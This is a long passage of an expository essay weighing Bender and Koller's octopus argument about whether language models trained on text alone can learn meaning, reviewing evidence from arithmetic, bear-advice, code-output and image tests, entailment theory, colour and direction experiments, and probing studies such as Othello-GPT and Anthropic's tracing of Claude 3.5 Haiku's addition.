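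Additional training on sums didn't help GPT-2 much either. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), a GPT-2 with this training reached 53% on two-digit addition and scored at or near zero with four and five digits. The paper attributes this to the way the numbers were written, and concludes that GPT-2 can't learn to compute unless the numbers are split into units, tens and so on. Size and number format therefore seem to explain GPT-2's mistakes better than a lack of meaning does.

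Bender and Koller could reply that adding never required meaning, because a rule for manipulating digits is enough. This would save the argument that language models lack meaning, but they would have to give up their statement that sums require interpretation into an external world. GPT-2's wrong answers would then no longer be a sign that it lacked meaning.

The authors' prediction would have been more accurate if it had been about reliability. GPT-3 got nine out of ten five-digit additions wrong, so it was too unreliable to use for adding up a bill.

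### Could a calculator explain the sums?

Bender said in 2026 that firms could send sums to a calculator, in which case we could learn nothing about the language model from the right answers. This is often a fair point about current products, since many include a code interpreter, and a model that can use one has little need to add long numbers unaided.

Using a calculator doesn't explain the GPT-3 results, because a calculator doesn't become less accurate as numbers get longer or fail to carry digits. In a small case study in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the testers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 gave 99999999 again, though 12345678 plus 8765432 is 21111110. A system that relied partly on how the problem looked might make this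 mistake, but a calculator would not.

Loeber, in *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, found a similar decline in a later model with post-training. GPT-4 was given twenty multiplication problems for each quantity of numbers to multiply. It got 95% right with two numbers under 100, 30% with three and 5% with four, while a calculator would have got them all right. The percentages are rough with so few problems, but a drop from 19 correct answers to 1 is far too large to be chance.

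### Advice about a bear

For the bear test, Bender and Koller wrote the opening of a story for GPT-2 to continue. In it, a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that all he has is some sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what he can do. Bender and Koller also tried other characters, but GPT-2's completions were best with these two.

In one completion, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick, running to the store, and later giving the bear all of the sticks. In another, he says to strap the sticks to one's chest and run. In a third, Robinson is to hold the sticks over his head, and then his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. When Crocodile Dundee replaces the survivalist, the advice is to hug the bear and die. Bender and Koller observed that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks. They thought the advice was useless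 because GPT-2 didn't know what the prompt or its own sentences meant.

Julian Michael objects in *To Dissect an Octopus* that this test and the sum both asked GPT-2 to do something it was never trained to do. The octopus spends years learning to imitate B and is then tested on imitating B. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and many pages that begin with someone shouting about a bear are jokes or bad fiction, so a continuation can be a good prediction and still be terrible advice.

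Michael gives a simpler case from experiments by the linguist Allyson Ettinger. When she had BERT fill the gap in "A robin is not a ____", its top predictions were "robin" and "bird". BERT's task was to predict a likely word, and true statements aren't always the most likely ones, since people seldom write down what everyone knows. So these wrong answers don't necessarily show that BERT lacks information about what a robin is.

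The GPT-3 scores give a rough idea of how much this objection matters. A few solved examples raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 34% to 80%. The examples could hardly have taught GPT-3 to add, so they probably helped mainly by showing what sort of text should come next. But small models still did badly with examples, so the objection doesn't fully excuse GPT-2. And if a model's defenders can blame every failure on a badly worded prompt, no failure will ever count against the model. Michael warns both sides against such excuses.

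The blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of Bender and Koller's prompts to GPT-3 in 2020. According to Michael, GPT-3 got the sums right and produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. GPT-3 was still a pure model at the time, so the claim applies to it. Michael isn't very impressed, because Gwern had to design the prompt carefully and the advice resembled the US National Park Service's published wildlife advice, which was almost certainly in the training data. Bender and Koller meant the bear as an emergency unlike anything the octopus had overheard.

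Michael is right that recalling a leaflet isn't the same as coping with a new situation, but A wouldn't care where the advice came from as long as it worked. A bear attack isn't a new situation for a model trained on much of the web, so a fair version of the test would need an emergency that nobody has written about.

The coaxing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a model. The blog post *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports that a critic named Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended on whether he had a TV. Smith argues that this happens because such systems "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean". By 2022 OpenAI also offered versions of GPT-3 with post-training, and Smith may have used one of them.

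Benchmarks test a model's practical advice more thoroughly than a handful of prompts can. Gyges points to ones with questions such as how to separate egg white from yolk using a water bottle. One such benchmark, PIQA, offers two answers to each question, so guessing gives 50%. *A Survey on GPT-3* lists GPT-3's score as 81% without examples. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, and some of the questions may have been in the training data, but a system that had learned nothing useful about everyday objects wouldn't score so far above chance. Still, a system that gets a fifth of such questions wrong is too unreliable to consult when facing a bear.

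Later models did better. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) repeated 80 examples from a set of tests on which GPT-3 had done badly in 2020. The newer version was "much less apt" to give bizarre answers, and its errors were subtler. For *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness?*, the website MakeUseOf asked ChatGPT survival questions. ChatGPT's advice on wolves was to stay calm, not run, look big and keep eye contact, and its advice on fighting a bear was similar. But OpenAI had given both of these later systems post-training, so the claim doesn't cover them, and their better answers don't show what a pure model could do.

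The same uncertainty applies to an example that Gyges offers in place of the coconut catapult. In early 2023, researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall. Its plan was to set the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, lay the laptop on top, stand the bottle on the laptop and put the nail on the bottle cap. This version had supposedly seen only text. But a model trained only on text may not be "pure", because the instructions and example answers that developers use in post-training are also text.

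### Running Java after reading Java

Bender and Koller expected that a model trained only on Java code couldn't state what a program will output. They made an exception for code with unit tests, but only if the model's developers had equipped it to identify and interpret the tests.

Michael argues that the learner may need very little equipping. Suppose a file contains a function f that doubles a number and adds one, and further down a unit test states that f(3) equals 7. A model that has read everything up to "f(3) equals" has to predict the next token, and the best way to do so is to work out 7. Over a great many unit tests, predicting the next token and running the function amount to the same task. Nobody has to tell the model what a unit test is. (In JUnit, the most widely used testing library for Java, the 7 normally comes first and the f(3) after it. The pair carries the same information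 in either order.)

Ordinary code contains weaker clues. For example, when programmers fetch an item from a list by its position, the number they use is nearly always within the list's length. A model could use many such regularities to work out what the numbers must be when the program runs, and from that, how Java does arithmetic. Michael cautions that programmers have habits in choosing which cases to test, and a model may not be able to tell those habits apart from the rules of Java.

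Early results favoured Bender and Koller. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google found that even their best models were generally unable to predict a program's output, even after additional training on that task. By 2024, models were better at this. CRUXEval, a benchmark from that year, consists of 800 short Python functions. Code Llama 34B, a model that Meta trained to predict code and other text, gave the right output for 46% of them. GPT-4, which has post-training, reached 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

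Code Llama is the nearest of these to the imagined Java learner. CRUXEval is not multiple choice, so 46% is far more than guessing would achieve, though too low for anyone to use the model to run programs. But Code Llama's training data contained unit tests and people's explanations of code, so it had the partial grounding that Bender and Koller allow for. To run their test as they first described it, someone would have to remove every unit test, explanation and printed result from the code before training. That experiment would be interesting for the theory of meaning, but it wouldn't tell us much about models trained on code as programmers write it.

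### Matching words to photographs

In the photograph test, the system has to count the jumping dogs in a picture and interpret a remark about it. Kim sees the picture and says "What a cute dog!" The system is then asked what is cute, and the correct answer is a region of the photo.

A model that takes in only text can't attempt this, because it can't receive a picture. Bender and Koller's version of the test avoids that trivial failure. Their system can process photos and produce English, but it has no information about which words go with which things.

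A neural network represents a sentence or an image as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and similar items get similar lists. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that embeddings from a text-only model and a vision-only model can line up closely after a linear transformation, which stretches and rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other. It concludes that patterns in text alone can encode "implicit grounding".

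This goes a bit further than the evidence allows. Someone still has to find the right transformation, usually by fitting it to pictures with captions, and Bender and Koller left out captions. It may be possible to match the two sets of points by their shape alone, much as the unsupervised translation systems matched French and English vocabularies. Even then, knowing that a picture belongs near the word "dog" isn't enough to count the dogs that are jumping. But the finding suggests that what the text-only model is missing could be small compared with what it has already learned.

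Michael makes the same point with colours. Imagine that the octopus has worked out from the islanders' messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what the scales refer to. One day he follows the cable ashore, and A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like, along with their opposites. He can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael says the octopus learned the meaning of the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

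Bender granted something similar in an online discussion of the 2020 paper, writing that language has so much structure that a system with a "toe hold" outside it could in principle get a long way. In May 2026 she also conceded that models trained on images and text together may meet the paper's definition in a very thin way. Both remarks fit the original argument, which allowed for meaning to be learned from text paired with something else, but they make the question one of degree rather than yes or no.

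### "Pure" models and the systems people use

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, with an earlier version of the problem set.

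Astra's score can't refute Bender and Koller's prediction about "Three plus five equals", because the prediction was about pure language models and Astra isn't one. Systems like Astra have been through post-training, can use tools and take in images, and the score doesn't show how much text prediction contributed. The GPT-3 results from 2020 are much better evidence on this point, though far less impressive.

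An absurd mistake by a chatbot in 2026 likewise doesn't confirm the no-meaning argument, because the chatbot has also trained on things the argument excludes. People on both sides tend to forget this. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which is teaching material, takes the octopus to stand for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 as well as GPT-2. GPT-2 fits, but the chatbot versions of the other three have all had post-training.

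Gyges argues from this that the argument either covers only systems trained solely on string prediction, which nobody at the frontier has built for years, or is being applied to current systems that its premises don't cover. Gyges compares the first case to a proof that telegraphs can't carry video. Gyges also notes that developers now train models on the results of running code, automatic proof checkers and human judgements of quality, among other things, and concludes that these models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own criterion.

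The 2020 paper supports the first half of this dilemma, since it excludes systems that also train on other tasks. But Gyges's conclusion about meaning goes too far. Bender and Koller wrote that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what people intended, and a passed unit test or a good rating represents only a little of that. So one can accept that current models have partial grounding and still doubt that they have much. Unlike the octopus argument, this one needs evidence about how much grounding a particular task takes. Someone who predicts that a hospital's chatbot will fail because it has learned from form alone is wrong about how it was trained.

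| Test | Prediction | Outcome | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three plus five equals" | Beyond any pure language model | GPT-2 failed. GPT-3, also pure, got 100% of two-digit additions but only 9% of five-digit ones | The prediction was false about capability, though reliability was poor |
| Advice about a bear | Without meaning, no useful advice | GPT-2 failed. GPT-3 gave sensible advice after coaxing. ChatGPT gives standard advice, but isn't pure | A pure model can reproduce useful advice. An emergency that nobody has written about remains untested |
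| Output of a Java program | Impossible after training on code alone | Code Llama predicted 46% of outputs for short Python functions | Real code and the text around it hold clues to what programs do. The strict version remains untested |
| Questions about a photograph | Impossible without a link between text and images | Text-only models can't take in a photo. Fitted transformations can align text and image embeddings | The prediction holds for text-only models, but the missing link may be small |

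## How much about the world can be learned from text alone?

Unit tests are only more text, but they gave the Java learner clues about what programs do. Ordinary prose should contain similar clues, because people mostly write it to tell each other about the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) restates the distributional hypothesis, an old idea from linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Coconut" and "mango" appear in similar sentences, so a learner could tell from text that they are similar things without having seen either.

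It is harder to say how much else a learner could find out from text alone. The answer depends on the text, not on what a particular learner does with it, just as the evidence in a criminal case may be enough to establish who did it even if the detective never works it out. A proof about an ideal learner can show what can be learned from the text, but we need experiments to find out how much of that a real model learns.

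### Asking whether two expressions are equal

Bender and Koller argued informally about Java. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the question into mathematics. They imagine a learner facing an unknown language in which every expression has a value. The learner never sees the values. It may only ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text to their left and right, and it always gets a true answer:

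ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here e and e′ are expressions, κ is the context, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. The questions represent clues found in real text. A programmer who writes a test asserting that f(3) equals 7 reveals the answer to one such question, and so does someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

The learner must emulate the semantics of the language by turning every expression into a representation, such as a number. A second program must then be able to take any two of these representations and decide whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. This program can't make any queries, so the representations must contain all the information about the language that it needs. Merrill and colleagues require every decision to be correct in every context.

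In a language that contains only whole numbers and plus signs, "2+6" is just three characters in a row to the learner. But the learner can go through all strings, shortest first, and get a yes or no on whether each one equals "2+6". The answer is no for "0", "1" and so on until it reaches "8", the ninth string on the list, so it represents "2+6" by the number 9. The search for "5+3" also stops at "8" and gives 9, while "2+7" gives 10. The second program then only has to check whether two numbers match. The search always ends because, if nothing earlier matches, the learner eventually reaches the string it started with.

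The learner has also done the sum, because the first match in this language is always the ordinary numeral. It would pass an arithmetic exam without having learned that a spider has eight legs.

The expression "2+6" has the value 8 both on its own and inside "2+6+4". Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, and they prove that a learner can emulate any such language.

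In most languages, what an expression stands for can depend on its context. "x+6" is 8 in a program that sets x to 2, and 11 in one that sets x to 5. "She" refers to different people in different sentences. A learner can sometimes still work out what such expressions mean, but Merrill and colleagues construct a case in which it can't. Each program in their example prints whether a number n, written in the program, is smaller than a hidden number M. M is the same throughout a language, but the learner doesn't know its value, which may be infinite. For any n, the learner can ask whether the comparison has the same value as "True".

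Suppose M is infinite. The learner tries larger and larger values of n, gets a yes every time, and stops after n = 1,000,000. If M had been 1,000,001, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But at n = 2,000,000 the comparison is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001, so the second program must be wrong in one of these languages. If the learner asks more questions before stopping, the same problem arises at a larger number. No algorithm that stops after finitely many questions can emulate every language of this kind, and in that sense the task is uncomputable.

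This partly supports Bender and Koller, because even unlimited, error-free clues about equality aren't always enough. But we can infer little from it about how often a learner would be wrong. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. For numbers up to a billion, that takes about 30 questions. The learner could then handle every program anyone was likely to write and still count as a failure under the theorem. A human programmer limited to the same questions would do no better.

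Real text is less helpful than this in several ways. A language model learns from what people happened to write, some of it false, and can't question an all-knowing source. The writers also disagree with each other. Merrill and colleagues show that if a learner finds out only that at least one author would call two expressions equal, even infinitely many answers may not settle whether the expressions are equivalent. And the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker, which their model leaves out.

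But text contains much more than statements of equality, and a person doesn't have to be infallible to understand English. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, though they expect it to be, if anything, harder to learn than code.

### What follows from what

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, got a more hopeful result from another clue, people's tendency to avoid saying things that add nothing. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so few people would say the second right after the first. They also wouldn't follow "I have two cats" with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, but they could add "One is orange", which is consistent with it and gives new information.

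In the simplest version of their argument, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said "John has at least two cats" is then exactly as likely to say "John has at least one cat" next as to repeat the first sentence, because everyone who believes the first also believes the second. The reverse isn't true, because some people who say that John has at least one cat think he has only one, and they may repeat themselves but won't say that he has two. Someone who knew no English could tell from these frequencies which sentence entails the other.

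Nobody talks like that, so they also model speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, by being informative without saying too much. A speaker with beliefs w produces a text z with probability

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is how much information z gives the listener, c is the cost of saying it (its length, for instance), and α is the weight the speaker puts on informing people. If x entails y, then in text by such speakers

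p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where xy is x followed by y, and $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares saying y twice with saying it once and stopping. The second y is completely redundant. If y is just as unlikely after x, it was presumably redundant there too, because x had already implied it. The original paper claimed that the two sides match only when x entails y, but a later erratum added an exception for cases where y almost contradicts x.

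An ideal language model would have all four probabilities exactly right. Anyone could use them to calculate which sentences entail which, apart from those exceptions. Text by such speakers therefore contains information about when sentences are true, even though the situations themselves never appear in it.

Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take far too much text. For four-word sentences, Merrill and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Every extra word multiplies the requirement by 21, so ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as much text as GPT-3's training data. A language model doesn't need to count, because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models would estimate these probabilities well enough. People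 so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make a model's estimate of p(yy) accurate.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard datasets of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. They scored each pair by the difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the equation. The score detected entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and on these datasets it generally worked better with better models.

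In theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but surprisingly, the models tended to give entailed sentences higher scores than others. The likely reason is that people are much more redundant than Grice's principles suggest. In six collections of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, while the theory predicted 0.001% at most. Many of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis or drew a conclusion. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery, salty oysters and then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

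A preference for sentences that share words with the previous one, the sort of shortcut that inflated BERT's scores, may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. After "Olivia saw Mia", "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each repeat one name, yet in tests of this type the entailed sentence still tended to score higher. With "and" and "or", however, the test worked better in its original direction, and Merrill and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. So text carries information about entailment, and models trained on text learn some of it, but this test isn't a dependable way to measure what they have learned.

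### Are relations between concepts enough?

A system could know that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" but still be unable to recognise a cat. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that such a system would have much of the meaning of "cat". They hold a view called conceptual role theory, in which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts.

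Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small square of paper, but a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. People would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. Nobody has considered every possible stamp in advance, so knowing the word can't mean knowing a list of the objects it refers to. Some meaningful terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", have nothing to refer to.

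If a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts, text is a good source of meaning. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's conceptual role, important for some words but not others.

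Piantadosi and Hill only partly answer Bender and Koller. They say that the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning, but Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent. Someone who writes about a perpetual motion machine still intends to communicate something, even though no such machine exists.

The other side can also reply that relations between words don't pick out objects. The octopus may learn that coconuts grow on palms and contain milk, but that won't help him find one if he can't recognise a palm or milk either. Similarly, north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and northeast lies between north and east. These statements would all remain true if everyone turned the names by 90 degrees, so that "north" meant east, "east" meant south and so on. A learner can also read that the sun rises in the east, but that only helps if they can already find the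 sun.

Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like. But they also write that having the right relationships lets you determine what a word refers to. If those relationships hold only between words, the compass is a counterexample. If they include relationships to sights and actions, determining what a word refers to depends on the kind of connection the octopus lacks.

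Still, a learner who has the relations needs very little else, as Michael argued about colours. Once someone points out north and east, the learner can work out the other directions. North alone isn't enough, because east and west could still be swapped. Bender and Koller are therefore right that expressions alone don't always determine what they stand for, but adding a few examples may determine much of it.

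### Colours and directions

Experiments with colour have tested whether text contains relations that match those in the world. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They placed the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. For each pair of the 18 most common names, they compared how similar the two colours look with how similarly BERT and two other text-only models represent the names.

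The match was modest but statistically significant. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree completely, BERT's best layer reached 0.26 when the colour names appeared in sentences from the web. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the relation was no longer significant. Violet was close to purple and pink and far from olive and black, both in BERT and in human vision. FastText, a simpler system that gives each word a single fixed embedding, reached 0.23, so finding much of this structure doesn't require a very sophisticated model.

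Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation from the models' embeddings to the colour space, and it predicted the colours of samples quite well. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they represented each sample by averaging the embeddings of the names people had given it. Some of the structure therefore came from the survey, since samples with similar names started out close together whatever the embeddings contained.

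*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points to evidence that some properties of geographical maps can also be recovered from which words occur together.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples are enough to connect such relations to something outside them. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with the word for its position, such as "northeast". They represented colours with the three numbers computers use, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. The models then had to name positions or colours that were missing from the examples. For instance, a model might see north and east and have to identify south and west.

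GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also changed the worlds. In the rotated versions they turned the compass or the colour space, or swapped pairs such as left and right. This changed every answer but preserved the relations between the words. In the random versions they assigned the words arbitrarily, which destroyed those relations. A model that had only memorised the usual answers should do badly in both versions, while one that used the relations should do badly only in the random worlds.

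| GPT-3's first answer correct | Original world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones, so it was using the relations. The GPT-2 models got 6% to 14% right in the original worlds, where guessing randomly among the eight compass directions would be right 13% of the time. As with addition, the abilities appeared in the largest model.

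These scores are far from reliable, though. Even for compass directions, GPT-3's first answer was wrong about 70% of the time, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When only one of its three answers had to be right, its score on compass directions rose to 60%. The "worlds" were also text. GPT-3 learned to connect words with grids of digits, and someone would still have to connect the grids with actual places. But a camera and some software could do that, and the experiment suggests that the model wouldn't need to relearn every word.

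Later work, like the 2026 evidence on aligning text and image embeddings, has studied this gap using images. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) tested how well image encoders, which turn pictures into embeddings, capture the attributes that people associate with things. Encoders trained on both language and pictures did well on every type of attribute tested. This is good evidence that the two sources work well together, but it can't show how much a system could learn from text alone.

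### Tasks that text cannot settle

Sometimes the same text calls for different answers in different situations. A system that has only the text can't tell the situations apart, so it can't be reliably right, however much it has read. The hidden number M was an artificial case, but there are plenty of ordinary ones:

- **Identifying something present.** Someone holding a coconut types "Is that one ripe?" The message is the same whether it is ripe or not.
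- **Facts that came later.** A model that finished training in June can't know who won a match in July. It can only guess from what it knows about the teams.
- **Private context.** "Should I accept her offer?" may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down, or on an email that was never in the training data.

These limits have little to do with whether the system understands language. A botanist asked about the coconut by telegram couldn't answer either. So a model's failure at such a task isn't evidence that it lacks meaning, and training it on more old text won't provide the missing fact. For a football result or a private email, a search engine or the user can supply that fact as text, and a text-only model can then do the task. To answer the question about the coconut, the system needs a camera or a person who will look at the coconut and describe it.

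Other tasks fall in between, because text narrows down the answer but doesn't fully determine it. In the colour survey, people used 122 names for 330 samples, so a colour name alone often won't identify the right shade of paint, though the manufacturer's colour code will.

Text is enough in principle when the question and the public record together determine the answer. This covers adding numbers, checking whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, predicting the output of a program in a well-documented language, and looking up facts that many people have written down. It also covers translation when the passage makes clear what its words mean. Never having seen a coconut does not make these tasks impossible for a model. But a particular method may still fail at a task that is possible in principle, as the plan to find entailments between ten-word sentences by counting does.

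## What do language models compute when they produce a correct answer?

Someone who gets 95 for 36 + 59 may have carried the 1 or looked up the answer in a table of sums. Both methods give the right answer here, but the table only works for the sums it contains. Similarly, a language model may learn a cruder method that works most of the time, even if its training text contains everything the task requires.

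### What "pattern matching" could mean

People who say that a model "only matches patterns" may mean that it repeats stored answers, or that it relies on shallow associations between words, as GPT-2 did when it linked bears with sticks and running. Some use the phrase for anything a system has learned from regularities in data.

Stored answers don't help with new questions. Shallow associations work until the usual association points to the wrong answer, which is how researchers caught BERT relying on shared words. A learned rule for carrying digits does work on new sums, but it is also pattern matching if that term covers every computation learned from data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that nearly everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count. In that sense the term applies to every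 trained model, so we can't use it to predict how well any of them will do.

### Reading activations and changing them

Tests on new questions can rule out stored answers. Shallow shortcuts are harder to rule out because a model that uses them can pass many tests, so researchers also look at the model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Unlike the model's parameters, they change from one text to the next.

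In probing, researchers choose a quantity that the model may be keeping track of, such as what is on a certain square of a game board. They record the activations x for many inputs and train a small second model, the probe, to predict the quantity from x. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a step in between:

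p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a probe can accurately predict a quantity from a model's activations on inputs the probe wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that quantity.

Being able to recover the board position from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. It also doesn't show that the model worked out the position, because a powerful probe might do so itself. If the activations held only a list of the moves so far, a good enough probe could work out the position from that list.

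Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing the activations until the probe reads a different value, letting the model continue, and checking whether its output changes to match.

### A board learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applies both methods to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

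Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. They did not give it the rules or a description of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games in which software chose legal moves at random, and another on about 110,000 championship games.

The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time on games it hadn't seen, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and made a new training set without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The model trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games, including games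 with the missing opening, which it couldn't have memorised.

Linear probes got the contents of a square wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. Since the same kind of probe did so badly on the untrained network, the probe alone can't explain the low error rate on the trained one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why the linear probes had failed on this model. They were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on that distinction work well. It is also more useful to track, since the rule about trapping discs is the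 same for both colours.

Then came the intervention. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step, using

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where B′ is the board with that one square changed, L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. They did this in 1,000 positions that could occur in a game and 1,000 that couldn't. For each one they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board, counting both missing moves and wrongly included ones. Without the intervention there were about 2.6 errors per position. With it there were 0.12 in the possible positions and 0.06 in the impossible ones.

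The impossible positions are the most convincing evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model can't have learned which moves tend to follow them. The result also holds across different networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

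### Following a robot through a grid

Othello-GPT had no programs or sentences to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2023) came closer to the Java test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. Their programs steer a robot around an 8×8 grid with five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples gave, as text, five starting grids, the five grids that result from running a program on them, and then the program. The text never showed the grid partway through a program.

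After training only on next-token prediction, the model was given new sets of grids and had to write a program that fitted each set. It succeeded 92.4% of the time. It learned what programs look like well before it learned what they do. Halfway through training, about 10% of its programs were correct. Three-quarters of the way through, its text was much more varied and program-like, but still only about 25% of its programs were correct. The rate rose above 90% in the last quarter.

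Jin and Rinard probed for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle, at each point as the model wrote a program. They combined the three accuracies into a single score, which was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for their most powerful probe. The score rose along with the share of correct programs.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model kept only a record of the commands, which the probe then learned to run. They gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for instance. They then worked out where the robot would have gone and trained new probes to read that from the same activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the score fell from 79% to 67% with a medium-sized probe and from 82% to 76% with the largest.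 When they only swapped left and right, which mostly gives a mirror image of the original path, the score fell by about two points.

So the model seems to have tracked some of what its programs were doing, though the fairly high scores under the wrong meanings suggest that the larger probes computed much of this themselves. Jin and Rinard call this experiment an intervention, but they never changed the model's activations, so it is weaker evidence than the Othello experiment that the model uses what the probe finds. The programs also had no loops or conditions.

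The grids serve much the same purpose as the unit tests for which Bender and Koller made an exception, but nobody equipped this model to interpret the grids.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Both of those models were small and trained on artificial data. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, processes short prompts. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of "features", units that tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

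To add 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total of around 92. The other handled only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that led to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or swapped features, the answers changed as this account predicts.

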